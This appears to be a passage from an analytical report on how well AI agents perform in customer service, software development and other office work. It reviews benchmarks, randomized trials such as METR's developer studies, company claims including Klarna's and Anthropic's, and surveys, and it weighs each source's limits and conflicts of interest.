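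A bank also needs an agent that behaves the same way every time, so Sierra reports how often an agent passes a task on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 did so on 20.6% of tasks, compared with 37.4% on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would pass all four only about 2% of the time (0.374⁴). The actual figure is much higher because the agent passes some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

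That pattern suits firms that can tell the two kinds of task apart, because they can give the agent the tasks it handles reliably and escalate the rest. But a single success is weak evidence that the agent handles a task reliably. When GPT-5.5 passed a task once, it had about a 55% chance of also passing the other three attempts.

Agents score lower on tests that use speech. Sierra, where Yao and colleagues built the original test, reported in 2026 that text agents which reason before replying completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clean audio and 26 to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or an e-mail address and could not identify the customer.

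Complaints are also harder than routine requests. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 simulated complaints from real ones posted on the social network X. The customer reveals details gradually, so the agent has to ask for them. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the seven models tested, averaged between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5 across five industries. Agents tended to offer compensation before they understood the complaint. They did better at choosing a suitable remedy than at treating the customer well during the conversation.

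Agents' performance is easy to improve in some respects. A written procedure raised GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92, and training on complaints let a small model match much larger ones on several measures. GPT-5 was also the main judge, which is a reason for caution, although it rated DeepSeek's model slightly higher than itself.

These tests have an advantage over resolution rates because the seller can't count a customer's silence as success. Alibaba.com's president similarly recommended in Fortune (2026) that agents be judged on whether they finish the job, not on how plausible their answers are. The company has published a test of 107 tasks from its own business, including after-sales service.

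### Klarna, Salesforce and Air Canada

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, an agent by the definitions used here, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that this equaled the work of 700 full-time workers, that the average problem now took under two minutes instead of 11, that customers were as satisfied as before, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The company did not say whether the conversations it compared were similar. If the AI took the easy questions, the drop in average time would exaggerate the time it saved.

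In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes this as scaling down the AI system. But in November Klarna reported that its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time workers, more than at the start. The company seems to have brought people back for difficult conversations while the AI continued to take on more of the others.

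Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Salesforce then explained that it had stopped filling vacancies in support and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. In July 2025, according to a press report that Nesterenko cites, Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases by 5%, which is too little to explain a 44% cut in staff. Cases may have fallen much further since then, or the remaining workers may have become faster, but Salesforce has not published figures that would settle the question.

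In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

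The amount was small, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The chat also took place before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply to them too, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. An agent that can also issue refunds can make more kinds of mistakes that bind the firm.

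### Surveys, and the case for newer agents

In a survey of 815 customer support decision-makers in 12 countries, human workers with AI help were the most common choice in all six functions, from billing to complaints, according to CXM's *Autonomous AI Lost the Contact Centre to Humans and AI, Study Reveals*. They came ahead of autonomous agents, older automation and people working alone. Ryan Strategic Advisory ran the survey for TELUS Digital, which provides outsourced customer service and so has an interest in that answer. Respondents could choose several approaches, so the survey measured how popular each one was, not how well it worked. Only a third of the firms used AI tools to check the quality of their service.

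In an October 2025 survey of 321 support managers by the research firm Gartner, only 20% had cut staff because of AI. Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had made such cuts would rehire by 2027. It also expects agents to resolve 80% of common support problems without human help by 2029. These are forecasts and don't show how well agents perform now. They are compatible if firms rehire people for the remaining problems, which are likely to be the longest and most difficult.

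A 2026 agent would almost certainly finish more than 35% of the chats that Alibaba's agent took on in the Taobao study, and many more chats would be suitable for it. Scores on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks have risen from under 50% to over 80% since 2024, and Fin's reported resolution rate rose by 22 points in about a year and a half. Lauren Lu, a co-author of the Taobao study, agrees that the systems are improving but thinks full automation of customer service is still far off.

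On Taobao, customers gave the lowest ratings when they were upset and when the AI agent worked alone, even though problems the agent handled alone stayed solved as often as those handled by a human. Better problem-solving would not necessarily raise these ratings, though a more natural style might.

Suppose the agent were used more widely and the 2024 effects stayed the same, with ratings down 0.41 points on the agent's chats and up 0.09 on the rest. The average rating would fall once the agent took more than about 18% of chats, and at half of all chats it would be 0.16 points lower. This probably overstates the loss, because workers relieved of half their chats would have more time for each remaining customer. Measuring how much that helps would require another randomized trial, with a current agent and a much larger share of chats.

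## How well agents perform in software development

AI tools have so far increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that adopting AI tools led them to write about 17 times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software. Estimates of coding productivity therefore depend on what researchers count.

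### From code to product

People often treat code written, tasks finished, changes merged and kept, and products delivered as the same thing. Code written is the easiest to count, in lines or in commits (saved sets of related changes). A task is finished when the programmer has fixed the bug or added the feature. A change is merged and kept if reviewers accept the pull request and the team doesn't later remove the code. A product is delivered when people can install or use the new version.

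Work can be delayed or lost between any of these stages. A programmer may throw away half of what an agent writes. A reviewer may reject a finished fix or leave it waiting for a week, and a team may merge fifty changes into a product that no customer wants.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 for writing code and 70 for everything else, such as talking to customers, design, review and testing. If an agent makes the coding three times faster, the coding takes 10 days and the project takes 80, so the team could finish 25% more projects in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 70 days. The argument goes back to Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on computers with several processors, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites in its study of AI-assisted work.

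The other 70 days may also change. If 15 of them are for code review, and the extra code raises that to 29, the project takes 94 days and the team saves only 6%. Agents can also shorten the other work, for example by writing tests. If they saved 10 of those 70 days and review took no longer, the project would take 70 days.

### Trials of code assistants

The first trials tested code completion. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers finished their tasks substantially faster with GitHub Copilot, according to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026).

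*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, describes three randomized field experiments on a coding assistant with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Using the assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed by about 26% on average. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers used it more and gained more. Customer support assistants also helped new workers most. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

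*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) points out that results differed widely between the three experiments behind the average. It also warns that 26% more finished tasks does not mean 26% better software or 26% more economic output.

Programmers who work faster with AI can also end up understanding less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes a randomized trial that Anthropic ran with junior engineers and published in January 2026. Those who used AI finished slightly faster but scored much lower on a comprehension quiz. This matters for the later stages, because programmers who don't understand the code will have trouble reviewing it.

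### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known evidence against large gains. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

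Dubach reports that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR attributed the slowdown partly to the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. The developers knew their projects well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than newcomers would.

METR (2025) considered it much safer to conclude from the result that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. Many people drew the second conclusion, which METR suspected might be false. The poor estimates are a reason to discount surveys that ask people to rate their own productivity. For example, 91% of the 554 agent users in Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) said that agents had improved or revolutionized their productivity, although 41% ran into problems at least daily. Temporal sells software for building with AI, and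 the survey left out anyone who had tried agents and stopped.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It has data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code bases from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Again, METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
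|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers (10) | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers (47) | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both are compatible with no effect. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

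The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

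Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The average cut is 22%, but METR would measure only 5% if the developer kept those two tasks out of the trial.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had banned AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Recording time is likely to get harder, since Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

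*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, put the overall time saving at about 6%. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The figure rose to 20% under assumptions chosen to favor AI. Selection could therefore hide a substantial gain, but the data give no evidence of the several-fold gains that some developers report.

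Time saved may also be a poor measure of value. Some developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents, and others said the finished work differed in quality or in the number of tests it included. METR's May 2026 survey therefore asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR warns that respondents have difficulty answering such questions accurately.

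### From typing to delegating

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made the agent the default way of working. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* reports this result on the website of Cursor, which sells the agent. Merged pull requests are closer to a finished product than lines of code are, but the figure counts a one-line correction the same as a new feature and doesn't show whether the team kept the changes.

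Sarkar found that agents moved programmers' work from typing code to delegating it, which favored people who could describe a task well. For each additional standard deviation of work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. Users who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. In the earlier trials, by contrast, code completion helped less experienced developers most. This shift is consistent with Hitzig and colleagues' finding that Claude Code sessions succeed more often when the user knows the subject, although differences of one or two percentage points are small.

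Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) similarly conclude in *More Than Productivity?* that agents shift developers from implementing software to deciding what to build. This helps explain why measuring time saved on a fixed task misses part of the effect. It also means that programmers' decisions may limit how much software a team can produce.

### How gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues measured the same developers at several stages of production. They combined public GitHub data from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. The tools came in three generations: code completion, agents that work under a programmer's supervision, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

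The cumulative effect of adopting all three was smaller at each later stage.

| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Code completion and supervised agents both increased lines of code far more than releases. Code completion increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Supervised agents then added 741% to lines of code, 65% to pull requests and 20% to releases. The two increases in releases compound to 32%, so the total of roughly 30% seems to exclude any effect of autonomous agents, whose effect on releases might turn out to be larger.

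Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random. Developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would make the agent look more useful than it is. To limit this bias, the researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They also checked that adopting ordinary programming tools did not produce the same jump. They estimated that code completion raised commits by 36%, somewhat more than the 26% rise in completed tasks in the randomized field experiments, so some bias may remain.

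They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A. If human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by the factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives rather than on the effort people put in. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is low, plentiful code can't make up for scarce reviewers. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

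If θ is 0.5, a guess for illustration, the next stage produces 24% more when AI triples the code and 26% more when AI multiplies it by 17. No amount of code can push the gain above 26%. One stage further on, the gain is about 10%.

The actual gains in commits and pull requests were much larger than this, probably because agents also help with those stages directly. In the model, supervised agents help write commits and pull requests, while code completion affects only the code. By the same logic, a tool that made review or release modestly easier could do more for the final product than one that made coding much faster. The calculation also assumes that programmers don't spend the hours they save on later stages, though some surely do.

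Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Their total use in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

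This is a hard test to pass because people have limited time for apps, so many useful new ones might replace older ones without raising total use. Good applications may also take more than three months to attract users. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves, so an internal tool that saves ten employees an hour a day would not be counted. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that gap and note that they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

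### What happens in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers work with agents and what happens to the code. The dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code bases, with 229,000 prompts and two million tool calls. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and records whether the person or the agent wrote each line. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

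Users committed only 59% of the code that agents wrote and deleted most of the rest. After half of their prompts, they interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

These figures sound worse than they are. A language model scored each session out of 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50, and human raters gave similar scores on a sample of 100 sessions. Programmers often discover what they want by seeing a first attempt, so some corrections are just the next instruction. Programmers also throw away some of their own code, but Baumann and colleagues do not say how much, so the 59% cannot be compared with a human figure.

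However, the logs may miss sessions that users abandoned. The average success rating was 73. If 30% of all sessions went unrecorded and would have scored zero, the true average would be 51.

The researchers sorted sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote nearly all of it, which is known as vibe coding. In 34% the person and the agent shared the writing, and in 25% the person wrote all the code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to more than 50% in recent months.

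| | Person writes all code | Shared | Agent writes all code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Letting the agent write everything was the slowest and most expensive way to produce a committed line. The session times leave out hours that people spent coding before or after a session, so methods with more human work look faster than they were. At $2.71 per 100 lines, 10,000 lines cost $271, which is little compared with a programmer's salary. Companies can therefore accept an inefficient agent if it saves enough of the programmer's time.

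The security figures are more worrying, at about five flaws per 10,000 lines for vibe coding and about one for a person working alone. An automated scanner found the flaws, and such tools raise false alarms and miss some real ones. The kinds of project could also differ, and a quick web application has more places for such flaws than a mathematical library. But if agents also produce many more lines, even a fair per-line comparison would understate the problem.

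The sample consists of early adopters who work in public and agreed to have their sessions recorded. Programmers at a bank, with stricter reviews and private code, might keep a larger or smaller share of the code that agents write.

### Agent-written pull requests

According to METR, Claude Code alone wrote roughly 4% of the commits on GitHub by early 2026. This figure doesn't show how many pull requests agents opened or how large those pull requests were.

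How often maintainers accept agents' pull requests is a weak measure of the code's quality, because it also depends on how strict the maintainers are. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites research in which agents produced more redundant code than human developers, yet reviewers were less critical of AI-written pull requests. If that is typical, projects are accepting code that they would have asked a colleague to tidy up. Redundant code works when it is merged, but it causes problems later, when a programmer fixes a fault in one copy and overlooks another.

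Evidence on later defects is thinner and comes mostly from companies' own records. In a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, the software analytics company Faros AI found 9% more bugs in teams that used AI heavily. Those teams also merged 98% more pull requests, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). If both figures are team totals, these teams had about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, even though their average pull request was 154% larger. If the 9% is instead a rate, such as bugs per developer, the comparison is less favorable. Teams with many AI users may also differ in other ways, including how carefully they record bugs.

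### Anthropic's figure of 90%

According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The filing also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as the 2024 average.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 to $62 billion in all. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such documents, so the filing's numbers are probably accurate as counts, though what they count is a separate question.

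The 90% figure is the share of code written, the earliest of the four stages. It shows that engineers at Anthropic rarely type code themselves anymore. It doesn't show how much of the thinking behind the code was Claude's, how much of the code the company kept, how much sooner its products were ready, or whether it needs fewer engineers.

The increase in code volume is also a poor measure of productivity, although TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) describes it as one. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code increased 17-fold while releases increased by 30%. Agents may also write long tests or single-use programs, which can be valuable, but not in proportion to their length.

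The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If engineers contributed 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the engineers themselves would be writing 4.5 times as much as the 2024 average, which is implausible when an agent does most of their coding. Either Claude's share of the code is closer to 98%, or one figure counts contributions and the other counts the amount of code.

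Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). An agent can therefore write nearly all the code while people still direct most of the work.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in the journal *Science*, found a similar gap on GitHub. It used a program that recognizes AI-written code to analyze more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The study came out in January 2026, so much of its data probably predates the spread of agents. It also measured output by counting code contributions, which makes AI's effect look larger than counting releases would.

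*AI-driven Software Development* concludes that the amount of generated code is not a meaningful measure of success. It recommends measuring the time from request to delivery, the number of defects, security, ease of maintenance and developers' satisfaction instead. Anthropic could report most of these if it wanted to show that the extra code was useful.

### Review as the new bottleneck

Reviewers still have to check code, and agents have given them much more to read. In the Faros AI data, the time spent reviewing a pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Those teams finished 21% more tasks, but their companies did not release software more often, deliver changes sooner or have fewer failed releases.

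*Queue & AI* (2026) examines how time saved on single tasks affects a whole workflow when work competes for scarce human attention and sometimes comes back for correction. When work has to queue, delays can grow much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and receives eight, arriving at random moments. In the simplest queueing model, each one spends an average of half a day waiting and under review. If agents raise the number to 9.5 a day, an increase of 19%, the average rises to two days. At ten or more a day, the queue grows without limit.

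A team can shorten the review queue by checking code less carefully, but this moves the risk to customers. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) argues that AI shifts the work of checking rather than removing it, and that this work often grows as AI output becomes more complex. Tests catch only some errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A reviewer who knew only programming would probably have approved the code.

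*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* mentions AI-assisted review and automated checks as ways to add review capacity. If these work, the bottleneck may be temporary, much as completion tools gave way to agents that also run the tests. An AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same kinds of errors as the agent that wrote the code.

### Companies' trust in automated checks

The bottleneck would largely disappear if companies let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone. In July 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies with autonomous agents, and 75% of respondents either allowed this for some changes or were building toward it within a year. In August the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

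The 56% consists of the 32% of companies that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were working toward it. A drop in the total may therefore mean that companies put their plans on hold, not that they withdrew permission from agents already in use.

Of the 140 respondents to the August survey, 16% did not use autonomous agents, leaving about 118 who did. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% could easily be off by nine percentage points, and these respondents were not a random sample. Both surveys relied on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. A real decline is plausible, but it was probably smaller than 19 points in a month.

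In the survey, 61% of companies that test agents or other AI features before release reported that at least one had passed the tests in the past 12 months and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The survey doesn't include the number of successful releases, so a company with one failure in a thousand counts the same as a company with one in ten. When asked which reliability investment would grow most, 30% named human review, slightly ahead of monitoring software in live use.

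### The case for large gains and the case against

Supporters of coding agents can argue that the agents are improving faster than researchers can measure them. Tasks took longer with AI in METR's first trial and somewhat less time in its second, even though the developers who expected the most from AI had left out some of the tasks where it would have helped most. The data of Demirer and colleagues end before the newest agents, which can finish much longer tasks. Companies also need time to reorganize review and release around the extra code. If releases have already risen by 30% when most teams still work as they did in 2022, the gain from reorganized teams could be far larger. On this view, flat use of new phone apps is irrelevant because much of the benefit is in private tools that nobody sells.

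Skeptics can reply that the evidence gets weaker as the claims get larger. Randomized trials found that developers completed 26% more tasks with code completion, while METR's results for newer tools are too uncertain to rule out no effect. The larger effects come from observational data, Cursor's account of its own users, or Anthropic's count of its own code. Developers' impressions are unreliable, since METR's volunteers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Some harm also comes after the studies end, from security flaws that nobody has yet exploited and code that no one on the team understands.

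The evidence supports optimistic claims about single tasks more than those about finished products. A programmer with a well-described bug and good tests probably saves time with a current agent, and each attempt is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the programmer discards two in five. Claims that whole teams deliver several times as much software go well beyond anything researchers have measured. A convincing test would randomly assign current agents to entire teams for a year, then count the features customers still use and the faults they report.

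## Whether agents are spreading to other work

Office workers outside software and customer support are adopting AI agents quickly, but few studies have measured how well the agents perform. In the first half of 2026, the number of weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold, with the fastest growth outside software development. But on tasks that automatic tests can't grade, even the best models still fall short of what employers expect of their staff.

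Some observers conclude that law, finance, sales and administration will follow software within a few years. Others expect the spread to take much longer, even if models keep improving at their current speed.

### The case that other work will follow quickly

Supporters of this view point first to how quickly models are improving. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold in a year to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is longer than most office assignments take.

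Coding agents can also do work other than programming, because contracts, spreadsheets and e-mails are files too. An agent that can search a folder of code, write a short program and check its output can also compare two hundred invoices or extract the payment terms from a stack of contracts. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT Work, and Anthropic sells Cowork, to people who want this kind of help without having to program.

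Supporters add that firms let agents do less on their own than the models could manage. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy compared the longest turns in Claude Code, about 45 minutes, with METR's estimate that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose, because an agent may do five hours of human work in 45 minutes. But most turns were far shorter, so the models could probably do somewhat more on their own.

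OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report on its business customers, accounts for software's early lead in much the same way as the two explanations given earlier. OpenAI expects larger models, better reinforcement learning and deliberate work on tests such as GDPval to help other office work catch up.

Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to its usage data. Close to six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks in 12 months, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them. These respondents are heavy users, so they probably think better of AI than their colleagues do.

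### The case that it will follow slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to change society slowly, even though they call advanced AI transformative and think its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will limit AI's effects more than the models will. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years. They treat that as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs.

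They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The three researchers have just founded a non-profit to study such bottlenecks, so they have a stake in the bottlenecks being important, though a much smaller stake than OpenAI has in selling agents.

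The usual historical comparison is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines. Many owners first replaced it with one large electric motor and left the building and the work as they were. According to Johnston and colleagues, the larger gains came only when firms used smaller motors, which let them rearrange the factory floor and change the order of the work. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the delay between the first central power station and these gains at nearly 40 years.

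A law firm that gives its junior lawyers an agent, but keeps the same layers of review and still bills by the hour, is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same layout. It may save some time on drafting without finishing cases any sooner.

Johnston and colleagues accept the comparison but doubt the delay will be as long. Factory owners had to rebuild plants and scrap working equipment, whereas an office can try a new way of working with agents in an afternoon. The researchers have a fair point about experiments, but rules about who may sign a contract or see a patient's file take longer to change. The comparison also can't show whether the gains will be large, since some technologies with small early gains never produce large ones.

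### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston and colleagues, provides the most detailed figures on agent use beyond programming. It compares individual users (on free or paid personal plans), organizational users (on business plans) and OpenAI's own staff in the months up to June 2026. Much of the study measures how output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, were split between Codex and ChatGPT.

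| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for its monthly report. The share of all Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% by 11 June.

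The token shares are much larger than the user shares because a few heavy users produce most of the text. Among engineers with organizational accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average person's tokens, five times the share at the start of the year, but 88.3% of the engineers' combined tokens. Among legal workers, it produced 1.9% of the average person's tokens and 17.6% of the total. If 1.9% of legal workers used only Codex and the rest used only ChatGPT, each Codex user would have to produce about 11 times as much text as each ChatGPT user to reach 17.6%.

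Agents already produce a sixth of the text AI writes for lawyers, but the typical lawyer hardly uses agents. The two figures support different arguments about how far agents have spread in legal work.

By January 2026, OpenAI's engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff barely used it. Codex's share of output tokens in those departments reached about 20% in early April and about 75% a month later. In June, the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025, and the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many.

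People also asked for larger pieces of work. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those hours from the text of the requests, so the figures don't measure whether people got the work they asked for. The share also rises when people send more requests. If 1% of requests were that large, the chance of sending at least one in a month would be 2% for someone who sent two requests and 26% for someone who sent 30.

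All six researchers have ties to OpenAI. Some work there, and the two outside academics, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, were paid contractors. The user counts are probably accurate, since only OpenAI could have produced them and the paper explains how it did so. The use of tokens as a measure deserves more caution. OpenAI sells the use of its models, so tokens track its business more closely than they track the value of the work, and an agent can produce thousands of tokens without achieving anything useful. The researchers did not check whether the contracts, plans and analyses were any good.

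Moving from ChatGPT to Codex doesn't always mean handing over work. Codex used an outside tool in 60.3% of turns, compared with 21.9% for ChatGPT, so about 40% of Codex turns used none. A lawyer who types the same question into Codex instead of ChatGPT still counts toward the shift to Codex.

### What the same models in different settings imply

Johnston and colleagues argue that these gaps come not only from the model but also from users' surroundings. This supports the main premise of the slow view, that organizations limit the use of AI more than the models do.

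Rapid adoption inside OpenAI supports the view that agents will spread quickly to other work. The company's legal and recruiting departments went from almost no use to heavy use in about four months, during a company-wide push with training sessions and regular feedback. If other firms could do the same, organizational change would delay the spread by months or a few years rather than decades.

Few firms resemble OpenAI, though. Its staff know the models well, face no limits on use, can ask the people who built the product for help, and have an obvious reason to be seen using it. The product also changed during the same months, with new desktop apps and an update aimed at office work, so the training may explain only part of the increase. The 75% is a share of the text that AI produced for these departments, so it could rise that far while lawyers still did most of the legal work themselves.

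The design of the product matters as well as the workplace. Anthropic had a classifier rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each session left to Claude's judgment. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. People who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate, so switching an office from chat to an agent might change less than the gap suggests.

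The gap in AI use between firms outside the AI industry is also widening. In OpenAI's monthly comparison of its business customers, the 10% of customers with the heaviest use produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Use per person in the middle group only roughly doubled or tripled over a year, while METR's time horizons grew about tenfold. Tokens and hours are different units, but the comparison suggests that the typical firm's use is not keeping up with the models' abilities.

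### Who uses agents, and for what

The fastest growth has been in departments that had hardly started using agents. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), published in August, weekly Codex users at its business customers had grown 108-fold in legal work since February, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. At those rates, a company that started with one Codex user in its legal department and 500 in engineering would end up with 108 and 2,500, so engineering would still have gained nearly twenty times as many users as legal.

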